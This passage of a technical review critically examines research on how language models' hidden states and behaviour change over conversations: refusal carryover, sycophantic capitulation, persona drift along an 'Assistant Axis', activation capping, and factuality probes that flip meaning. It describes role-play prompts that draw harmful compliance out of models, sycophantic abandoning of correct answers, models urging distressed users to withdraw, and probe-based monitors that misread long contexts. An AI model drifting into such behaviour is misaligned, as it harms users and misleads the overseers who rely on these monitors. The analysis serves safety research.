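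Topics can explain the incomplete rotations as well. Suppose that each hidden state depends only on the current question and that the topics are of three equally common kinds:

| Topics | Refusals | Hidden state when refusing | Hidden state when complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dangerous | all | 60° | – |
| borderline | half | 45° | 15° |
| harmless | none | – | 0° |

The hidden state is at 55 degrees for the average refusal and 5 degrees for the average compliance, a difference of 50 degrees. In conversations that stay on one topic, the label changes only on borderline topics, where the hidden state turns by 30 degrees. The ratio of this turn to the full difference is 0.6, even though the hidden state keeps nothing from the previous turn. If the questions were in random order, a typical change of label would be between an average refusal and an average compliance, and the ratio would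 be 1.

In a further experiment, Simhi and colleagues put the questions in random order. The average rotation when the label changed rose from 0.77 to 0.89, and the trace for refusal fell to 1.09 on SORRY-Bench and 1.04 on Do-Not-Answer. They conclude that carryover disappears when the context is incoherent. The memoryless account predicts the same changes, because random order removes the similarity between neighboring questions.

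Shuffling the questions hardly changed the angle between refusals and other replies. On SORRY-Bench, the angle was 51.9 degrees when similar questions were asked in a row and 52.9 degrees when they were shuffled. On Do-Not-Answer, it went from 42.3 to 41.1 degrees. Persistence nearly disappeared with shuffling, so a wide angle cannot be enough by itself to keep a model repeating a behavior.

If the same angle can accompany a trace of 1.57 or 1.09, the trace is weak evidence about the angle. This also undermines an inference the researchers made about closed models. They found traces between 0.99 and 1.40 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets, and took their similarity to the open models' traces as an initial sign that closed models may contain geometric traps too.

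Two further experiments varied the order of topics. When conversations alternated between two topics, trace and angle were no longer correlated. The correlation returned, at 0.79, when the researchers kept only the cases in which the previous question shared the current topic and the question before that did not. They infer that the immediately preceding turn matters most. But both results depend on whether neighboring questions are alike, so a model without memory could again produce them. Comparing replies two turns apart in the alternating conversations could distinguish the explanations. Those replies share a topic, so their labels should still match if the questions are responsible, but should match much less if the immediately preceding reply is.

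### The same question after different replies

The best evidence for real carryover is the fixed-question check described earlier. Simhi and colleagues cut each dataset to 200 questions so that the same question would come up in many conversations. They kept the questions that Llama-3.1-8B had received both after a reply that showed the behavior and after one that did not, and then calculated how often the next reply matched the previous one. They give the two probabilities of a match for each dataset separately. Adding each pair, which they do not do, gives a figure comparable to the trace:

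| Dataset | Trace, similar questions in a row | Trace, shuffled questions | Sum with the question fixed (Llama only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Doubtful user | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Confident user | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Judging by the main results, the original seems to swap the two rows of probabilities used for the last column, but this does not affect the sums. A sum of 1.17 means that a refusal was 17 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after another reply. The difference was 57 points in the main experiment, averaged over three models. The researchers give no confidence intervals.

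The order of the behaviors also changes. The doubtful user now has the highest sum, although Llama's angle for that dataset is only 15 degrees. Do-Not-Answer has one of the lowest sums, although its angle is 54 degrees. The rank correlation between these sums and Llama's angles is 0.54, compared with above 0.77 for each model in the main experiment. With six points, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance.

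Even these sums may overstate the effect of the model's own replies. The researchers do not explain whether they compared replies within each question or pooled them across questions, and pooling would reintroduce the original problem. Suppose the model always refuses one question, which comes up nine times after a refusal and once after compliance. It never refuses another, which comes up once after a refusal and nine times after compliance. The pooled sum is 1.8, although the previous reply does not affect how the model responds to either question.

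Holding only the current question fixed also lets the previous one vary. A model that has just refused probably received a more dangerous request than one that has just complied, so it may be reacting to that request instead of to its own refusal. A cleaner experiment would keep all the user's messages identical and change only the model's previous reply.

The conversation does affect some replies. The researchers counted how many of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B received more than once got both labels. The share was 9.7 percent on SORRY-Bench, 16.4 percent on Do-Not-Answer and 33.3 percent with the doubtful user. When the questions were shuffled, the shares were 7.7, 17.4 and 25.0 percent. The model always chose its most likely token, so differences between replies to the same question must come from the rest of the conversation, apart from rounding errors. Most repeated requests on the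 refusal datasets got the same label every time, though a question that came up only twice had little chance to vary.

These results suggest modest carryover for refusal in one model and perhaps more for sycophancy. They do not show that the position of the hidden states causes it, because no experiment in the study changes a hidden state to see whether the behavior changes. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their work does not strictly demonstrate causality, but their lay summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning makes a much stronger claim: "Previous responses confine the LLM's internal state to a specific region". Confinement is also a poor description of how a transformer works, since it computes the hidden states of each reply from the whole text of the conversation. Consecutive hidden states may be close together simply because the questions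 and replies that produced them are alike.

### Forecasting a change of answer

He and colleagues also used chains of labels and hidden states, but in different models. They fitted most of their chains to Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, with smaller tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Because all four models are closed, the researchers trained their probe on an open model, Gemma 3 4B, for which they report no chain. The results therefore cannot show whether a chain's states match anything in the hidden states of the model it was fitted to.

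For the chains, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated one follow-up ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong") for nine more turns. They labeled each answer correct or incorrect. They used 80 percent of the data to estimate the probabilities of switching from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct, then compared the predicted accuracy with the actual accuracy in the rest. As in the debate study, these probabilities imply a level at which accuracy eventually settles.

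The predicted averages closely matched the observed ones. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the prediction for the tenth turn under "Think again" was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. But for GPT-4.1-nano, the chain's forecasts of individual answers had a mean squared error of 0.193. The model's accuracy ranged from about 25 to 30 percent, so always using its average accuracy as the forecast probability would give an error of 0.19 to 0.21. Knowing whether the current answer was correct therefore barely improved the forecasts. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the chain's error was 0.023, against about 0.24 for the constant forecast, because the model rarely switched between correct and incorrect answers.

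The long-run accuracies are extrapolations. Gemini's accuracy under "Are you sure?" started at 41.4 percent and never fell below 36.4 percent in ten turns, but the chain's long-run figure is 25.8 percent. At the observed pace, Gemini would need dozens more turns to get close to that figure, and the switching probabilities would have to stay constant throughout. The follow-ups seem to cause the decline within the ten turns, because Gemini's accuracy varied by no more than 2.8 points when the researchers repeated the question without them.

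The probe read the hidden state of the last token before each new answer. Predicting a change of answer is not the same as moving between the chain's two states, because a model that switches from one wrong option to another has changed its answer but is still incorrect. The probe's results depended heavily on the follow-up:

| Follow-up | Layer 0 | Best early layer | Higher layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
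| "Think again" | 0.50 | 0.89 (layer 3) | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| "You are wrong" | 0.50 | 0.58 (layer 5) | 0.51 to 0.55 |

The researchers left out "Are you sure?" because Gemma changed too few answers in response. The probe did little better than chance under "You are wrong", so the signal it detected under "Think again" was not a general sign that the model was about to change its answer.

It is also unclear what the reported values measure. He and colleagues say in their methods that they evaluated the probe by its accuracy, but in the results figure they label the values as predicted probabilities. An average predicted probability of 0.89 would not mean that the probe was right 89 percent of the time. The researchers ran no significance tests and give no error bars.

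Even if 0.89 is the accuracy, it could have a simple explanation. The signal was already at full strength by layer 3 of 26, which suggests that it reflects something close to the text. By the later turns, the context contained a string of single-letter answers, so the probe could have picked up how often the model had already switched answers. The researchers also do not describe keeping all turns of a question together when they split the data, so the probe may have learned which questions made the model unstable.

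Results can change greatly when a direction is tested on questions that were not used to compute it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes models about to abandon a correct answer from models about to keep it. They asked trivia questions, objected to the answers in one of four ways and recorded the hidden states just before the second reply. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the AUROC on held-out questions was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same method perfectly separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so it could find a direction when one existed.

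In Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, larger models gave stronger results. None of the five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters reached 0.70, the threshold the researchers had set in advance, while Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.78, Qwen2.5-14B 0.72 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.71. Gemma 3 4B, which scored near 0.89, falls between these two groups in size. It was tested on different tasks and follow-ups, but a score that high from a model of its size needs confirmation on questions the probe has not seen.

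Part of the signal in the larger models may come from the user's message. To control for question difficulty, Aamir and Bin Adil compared conversations in which the model kept its answer with conversations in which it abandoned its answer to the same question. Those conversations necessarily contained different kinds of objection. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned its answer more often after plain doubt than after emotional appeals, so a direction that only detected plain doubt would score above chance. The researchers found a sign of this in the network's first layer, which is too early to plausibly reflect a decision about the answer. More than half of that layer's attention heads, which combine information across tokens, exceeded their own chance thresholds.

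When the researchers ablated the direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the change, −8.3 to −1.2 points). Ablation had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they did not test it on the 14-billion-parameter model. As a control, they ablated the weak direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also had no clear effect. Ablating a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B would have been a better control.

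None of these AUROCs measures what hidden states add to other information about the conversation, but *Room to Reconsider* (2026) includes such a comparison. In its experiment, a model answered four-option questions, was challenged without being given new information, replied freely and then made a final choice. Adding a probe on the hidden states to the model's confidence in its first answer raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs. The gain is small, but the baseline is strong because confidence is also measured from inside the model and may not be visible in a transcript.

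The gain also depended on how long the model's replies could be. A probe trained on cases in which models corrected their own mistakes helped to predict when they would abandon correct answers, but only when the experimenters cut the replies short. With full replies, the probe did not improve on predictions based on confidence alone. This may be because a model with room to reason settles on its answer while writing, after the probe is applied. Steering did not selectively reduce the tendency to abandon correct answers.

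These experiments cover a single challenge or the same challenge repeated. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* examined conversations that changed from turn to turn, and found that refusal-related activation fell steadily as the models' replies became more compliant. Two quantities that both change over a conversation will be correlated whether or not one causes the other, so the useful test would be whether an unusually large fall at one turn predicts compliance at the next. The steady fall in the average could also hide abrupt changes that happen at different turns in different conversations, as with the rates of safe replies in long conversations.

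## Persona drift measured in activations

Besides refusal, analysts also describe staying in character as a state, one that an assistant can drift out of during a conversation. This persona drift is a good case for comparing labels with activations because researchers have recorded hidden states turn by turn in hundreds of conversations, most of which contained no attempt to make the model misbehave. Many other studies of drift use only text, and the two kinds of measurement do not always agree.

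### Drift in what a model writes

Early research studied characters that a developer assigns in the system prompt. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and, as Ko and Geiping recount, found significant drift within eight rounds. They attributed the drift to the attention mechanism giving less weight to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer.

A common way to measure such drift is to ask the same questions repeatedly. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, simulated people seeking advice by giving a language model an invented background and mood. They asked each simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals, then computed

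drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ)),

where *A*₀ is the answer before the conversation, *A*ₜ is the answer to the same question after turn *t*, and *E* is a separate network that turns text into a vector. Luo and Laban found less drift when the software marked each earlier message as the model's own or its partner's, instead of using the standard role labels. The largest reduction, in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions, was 0.75 standard deviations.

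This measure cannot distinguish a loss of character from a change that suits the character. A client who arrives anxious and gets good advice should describe her feelings differently afterward, but the formula counts that as drift. Low drift doesn't prove quality either, because a model can stick to a profile that was inaccurate from the start, as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) points out.

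Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the assistant's default character, instead of an assigned one, in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long working sessions with AI agents, most of them in software engineering. At chosen points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded it, so the question could not affect the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that named Python scored lower than one that denied having preferences. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. They defined drift as the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

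They tested 23 models on one session, and 17 showed drift of at least 0.30 points. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by 0.17 points according to the main judge. But the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so the judges disagreed on whether there was drift. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more.

Most of the 23 models had not written the transcript they were reading, yet their answers still shifted. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced nearly the same shift as the real ones, with average differences of 0.02 points or less. The kind of text in the context seems to matter much more than the order of events. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drift is movement between states, with a model reaching a drifted state by a particular path.

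### From 275 roles to one axis

To look for drift inside the network, researchers need a direction along which character varies. Runjin Chen and colleagues had supplied the method in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions computed from descriptions of single traits, such as sycophancy, and used to monitor or steer them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended it to whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded in four steps:

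1. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts. They combined these with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
2. A judge model sorted the replies into full, partial and no role-play. For each role with at least ten replies of one of the first two kinds, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of those replies.
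3. They averaged the hidden states in the same way for 1,200 replies in which the model answered the questions as its usual self.
4. They subtracted the average of the full role-play vectors from the average for the usual self. The result is the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position is the dot product of its average hidden state with the axis, scaled to length one. High values are assistant-like.

Step 4 is the difference-of-means method that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. Subtracting any two averages yields some direction, so a separate analysis of the role vectors alone gives better evidence that this one is important. Lu and colleagues computed the direction along which the roles differ most, then checked where the default Assistant lies on it. The Assistant was 3 percent of the way into the range covered by the roles, whereas on each of the next nine directions it was at least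 27 percent from either end. The main direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis in the middle layer of all three models, and it ordered the roles in nearly the same way in each.

Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant, and roles such as bard and ghost lie far from it, but this construction doesn't define a boundary between "Assistant" and "not Assistant". The space of roles also accounts for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations in ordinary chat replies.

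### Drift in four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models during conversations with simulated users. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 wrote the user's messages, which concerned coding, writing, emotional difficulties or the nature of AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The models under study had no system prompt.

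In coding and writing conversations, the average position moved slightly away from the Assistant end but stayed within the range typical of the Assistant. It moved much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for every model and every simulated user. The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning. Replies stayed near the Assistant end after bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions. They were furthest from it after emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what it experiences.

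Lu and colleagues found stability in coding, while Ding and colleagues, who also tested Qwen 3 32B, found that its answers drifted in all 57 working sessions, by 0.47 points on average. Differences in method may explain this. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues measured replies to a personal question asked after the work. A model could stay close to its default while it fixes a bug and still answer the next personal question differently. Ding and colleagues' sessions were also far longer and full of output from software tools.

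### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues tested how well a user's latest message alone predicts the position of the model's next reply. They turned about 15,000 user messages per model into vectors and fitted a linear regression. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that position depends most strongly on the latest message "rather than where it was before".

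The high figure does not fully establish that, because a message also reveals what the whole conversation is about. Replies in therapy conversations have lower positions on average, so a regression that only identified therapy messages would still explain part of the variance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation so far.

The low figure may arise because a change in position depends on two messages and the regression included only the later one, so it is not clear evidence that something other than the user moves the model along the axis. In a model with no inertia, position would depend only on the latest message and independent noise. If the message explained 65 percent of the variance in position and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain about a third of the variance in the change. But users tend to stay on a subject,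 and if that gave the effects of successive messages on position a correlation of 0.56, the latest message would explain 10 percent. Both published figures are therefore compatible with a model that computes its position afresh at every turn, although some inertia could produce them too.

Sending the same message after different conversations would measure inertia directly. A case study by Lu and colleagues comes close to this test. The user first told Qwen to play a broker who trades in inside information, and Qwen's position dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations then raised it, while questions about the broker's background lowered it. Qwen had consistently gone along with earlier unethical requests, but once its position was back in the Assistant's range, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated samples. The instruction to play the broker stayed in the context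 throughout. This behavior resembles a chain driven by user input more than one that moves by its own transition probabilities.

### Position and harmful replies

A reply's position would correspond well to the label "drifted" if it also determined what the model does next. Lu and colleagues tested this by pairing each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, giving 2,750 first turns. They followed each first turn with 440 harmful questions, asked separately, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

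The first reply's position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52), so position accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate. Harmful answers very rarely followed a first reply near the Assistant end, but further out the rate depended on the role. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

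Any cutoff on the axis would therefore put the angel and the demon in the same class. A low position shows that the model has left its default character, but not which character has replaced it. Position on the axis is also distinct from refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the refusal direction in two smaller models was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06.

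The experiment uses the position of the activations in one turn to predict behavior in the next, but the correlation does not show how much the position adds to a prediction made from the text alone. The role instruction was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so someone who had read it could predict, without any activations, that a model playing a demon would respond differently from one playing an angel.

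### Steering and capping

Lu and colleagues also changed the models' positions directly by steering. They selected 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models usually adopted while still identifying themselves as AI. When they steered away from the Assistant end, the models more often took on a new identity. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in the same direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

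To prevent drift, they developed a conditional form of steering called activation capping. It replaces a hidden state *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and *h* stays the same. Ordinary steering would push both vectors.

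The researchers applied the formula to every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the harmful questions alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

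This is evidence for the claim of control, but a few details limit what it shows about drift. A 60 percent drop from a starting rate of 80 percent would still leave 32 percent, so much of the harm does not depend on the position staying low. The researchers chose the threshold and layers by comparing results on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen combination look better than it is. They also describe the threshold as close to the position of an average Assistant reply. If so, capping alters many ordinary replies as well as drifted ones. Attributing the whole effect to this axis would also require a comparison with capping along a random direction.

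The figure of nearly 60 percent comes from prompts written to elicit a harmful character from the outset. For conversations that drift without such a prompt, the evidence is three case studies. In one, Qwen increasingly endorsed a user's belief that the two of them were uncovering a new kind of mind. In the other two, Qwen and Llama encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the models gave more measured answers or suggested contact with others. Keeping the messages fixed isolates the effect of capping well, but three conversations are too few to show how often it works.

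Ding and colleagues found a case in which restoring a model's position on the axis did not restore its usual way of answering. After a working session had lowered Qwen 3 32B's position, they steered the model back along the published axis. Its position recovered steadily as they increased the steering strength, but the judge's score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 points. They tested only one layer and four strengths, including zero. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects, so steering at more layers might have worked better.

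### The axis in other languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen 3 32B with 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, so the full set of roles is not needed to find the direction.

The axis depends on the language. Axes extracted in 30 other languages had similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, with generally lower values for languages with less text on the web. Sampling noise explains little of the gap. Two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.89 to each other, and correcting for that much noise would raise 0.38 only to about 0.41. Translation errors could contribute, because a language model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the results.

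The threshold for capping transferred even less well to other languages. When Qwen answered as its usual self, its average position was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages. A monitor calibrated in English would therefore classify ordinary replies in those languages as drifted, and capping would alter them.

Yoo and colleagues also tested steering, using a well-known prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character, together with harmful requests in nine languages. Steering toward the Assistant end reduced the rate of harmful help from 51 to 23 percent, and steering the other way raised it to 58 percent. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference, adding only 2.1 percentage points of harmful help when they steered away from the Assistant. As with the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared, directions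 that are far apart can have similar effects.

### A slide or a jump

The curves that Lu and colleagues plotted for therapy and philosophy are averages over up to 100 conversations, so their decline could reflect either gradual drift within each conversation or sudden jumps at different turns. For example, if 15 conversations each jumped from the Assistant end to the far end, with one jumping at each turn, their average would fall in a straight line. Midway through the conversations, gradual drift would put most positions about halfway between the two ends, while jumps would leave that region nearly empty. Conversations also ended at different times, so the later points on each curve average a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set.

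Single conversations are more informative. In the case study with Llama, the position fell slowly as the user became more attached to the model. In the broker conversation, it fell immediately and later rose and fell with the questions. Both patterns are consistent with the position depending on the user's messages, which changed gradually in the first conversation and abruptly in the second.

The answer may also differ between models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B that are active when the model speaks as a character and mostly inactive when it speaks as the Assistant. They link these features to drift along the Assistant Axis. They also ran ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, 12 with an emotional opening and 12 with a neutral one. After emotional openings, Gemma's feature stayed strongly active from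 the first turn, averaging 72 percent of its level in deliberate role-play. Llama's started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth turn. Neutral openings hardly activated either feature.

The contrast comes partly from the study's design. The researchers chose emotional openings that had already activated Gemma's feature in single-message tests, so Gemma was bound to respond at once. Llama's climb is an average over 12 conversations, so it could reflect sudden switches at different turns. In three of those conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical, so an active feature did not guarantee the behavior.

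Ding and colleagues measured the onset of drift in answers at closely spaced points in one session. An agent step is a single action, such as running a tool. The drift in points was:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
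| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step, Sonnet 4.6 changed somewhere between steps 5 and 25, and Opus 4.1 never clearly drifted. The margins of error are large, roughly ±0.2 to 0.5 points, but drift did not accumulate steadily in any of the four models over 1,500 steps. Across all sessions, drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterward.

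The most direct but weakest evidence for jumps comes from an exploratory experiment that a student posted on an online forum. It followed 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of them the model had instructions never to use contractions, and the rest tested safety instructions with adversarial prompts. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of those the change was abrupt, most often around turn 10. However, the student recorded hidden states only every five turns, so a gradual change over four turns could look like a jump. In the contraction dialogues, the change in behavior is also abrupt by definition, because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. The experiment covered one model and included no interventions.

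A model's behavior can change suddenly even when the underlying quantity changes steadily. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model's persona as a belief that the context updates by Bayes' rule. For example, if the odds of an unusual persona start at 1 to 729 and triple with each turn, its probability is about 1 percent after two turns, 10 percent after four, 50 percent after six and 90 percent after eight. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every turn, but most of the visible change happens between turns four and eight. An analyst labeling the replies would therefore see a sudden switch even though a probe tracking the log-odds would show a straight line.

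In this theory, steering changes the starting odds. Multiplying them by 9 would move the switch two turns earlier, and dividing them by 9 would delay it by two turns. The researchers tested the theory in five persona domains by adding examples to the context, and found both the S-shaped growth and the predicted shift. If the same holds in conversations, the label changes when steadily accumulating evidence becomes strong enough to show in the replies, and nothing special happens inside the network at that turn. Nobody has yet tested whether position on the Assistant Axis behaves like these log-odds, which would require comparing the two turn by turn in individual conversations.

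## Whether a reading keeps its meaning as the conversation grows

A turn-by-turn comparison assumes that the Assistant Axis, or any other direction, measures the same thing at turn ten as at turn one. Researchers usually fit a probe to short prompts, then score every later hidden state *x* with the same formula, *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is the direction and *b* a constant. If a refusal probe's score falls over ten turns, the model may have become less inclined to refuse, which is a change of state. But a change in the score's meaning can produce the same fall, either because the information about refusal has moved to another direction or because *w* responds to something else in a long context.

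Suppose hidden states contain only two numbers. At turn one, true statements have the vector (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0), so a probe that uses the first number separates them perfectly. At turn ten, true statements have (−1, 3) and false ones (1, −3). The old probe now scores every false statement above every true one, and someone who relied on it might conclude that the model had confused the two. Yet the groups are farther apart than before, and a probe that used the second number would make no mistakes. In a milder case, true statements might have (−3, 0) at turn ten and false ones (−7, 0). The old probe would classify them all as false, but the gap is still 4, and only the probe's constant term would need correcting.

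### Answers that change sides

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a factuality probe throughout whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, then filtered the results by hand. They gave Gemma each question twice, once as if it had replied "Yes" and once as if it had replied "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer word. This lets the probe score even answers that the model would never choose.

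They summarized the scores in a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose the correct answers to two questions score 2 and 1, and the wrong ones −1 and −2. The margin is 3 + 3 = 6. If a conversation changes the correct answers' scores to −1 and 0 and both wrong answers' scores to 1, the margin becomes −2 − 1 = −3, and the probe now rates the wrong answers as more factual. Adding the same number to every score leaves the margin unchanged, so a shift in the constant can't make it negative. Balancing the questions removes another distortion. If a conversation raised the score of every "Yes" by 3, questions with the correct answer "yes" would gain 3 and the others would lose 3, which cancels out.

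The first factuality probe was fitted to questions with no conversation before them. It failed after a three-turn prompt in which the user declared that it was opposite day and the model then gave wrong answers to two questions. Gemma's accuracy on general facts dropped from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, and the probe's margin turned negative. A direction for ethics also flipped. Both directions had probably tracked the answer expected of the model, which is normally the correct or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality probe with opposite-day versions of the questions included, so that it had to separate true from false answers whether or not the prompt reversed the model's behavior.

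They then applied this sturdier probe to two conversations that Gemma had not written, inserting the text as though it had. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed positive throughout both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's own topic became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's answers, in percent, changed in a similar way:

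| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The general facts serve as a control. The same direction still separated them at the same turn, so the long context had not simply broken the probe. Some of this stability comes from selection, since the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general facts in these conversations. But general facts also kept a higher margin than topic questions at the other layers where factuality was readable.

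Stability also depends on how researchers find the direction. Lampinen and colleagues tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions, without using the correct answers. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified at least 90 percent of the general facts correctly without a conversation. After a conversation, many of those directions classified even general facts less accurately than chance.

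The sturdier probe might still not measure truth. In the table, Gemma's answers about chakras flipped along with the readings, so a direction that tracked the answer expected of the model would have given the same result. Opposite-day training rules out only directions that follow the opposite-day instruction. A direction that tracks whether an answer fits what the speaker has been saying could pass the opposite-day test and still flip during the chakras conversation.

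### What makes the readings move

Who wrote the conversation made little difference. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, staying as close to the original user messages as its replies allowed, the readings for that topic flipped again. The side the model takes does matter, because in a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma played each side in turn.

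One further exchange also undid much of the change in the chakras conversation. The user asked for a review of the conversation, and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin for chakras moved well back toward the correct answers but did not become positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank at the same turn, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly. A reading can therefore change substantially while the behavior it is supposed to predict hardly changes.

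Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved them, and a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious moved them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the text presents it as having played the part than when the pretense is explicit. Two stories are weak evidence for this, particularly because they differ from the conversations in content and form as well as in framing.

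The smaller Gemma 3 12B showed weaker flips, and the 4B version hardly changed. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of its context. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result. Without any conversation, Qwen answered 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly, which is too close to guessing to give a reliable baseline for measuring a flip.

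The researchers used steering to test whether a direction keeps its effect on behavior. They fitted a new direction to the token just before the answer and pushed the hidden states along it. Without a preceding conversation, this made Gemma answer "yes" more often to both sets of topic questions. The push had much the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more common. A developer who had tested the intervention only on short prompts and the consciousness conversation would have missed this reversal.

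The steering experiment used vectors from a different position, so it does not show that the factuality readings control behavior. The main probe reads the answer after it is in the text, too late to influence which answer the model gives. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they studied few conversations and concepts and did not identify the mechanism behind the changes. They also note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

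### The same reply in a longer context

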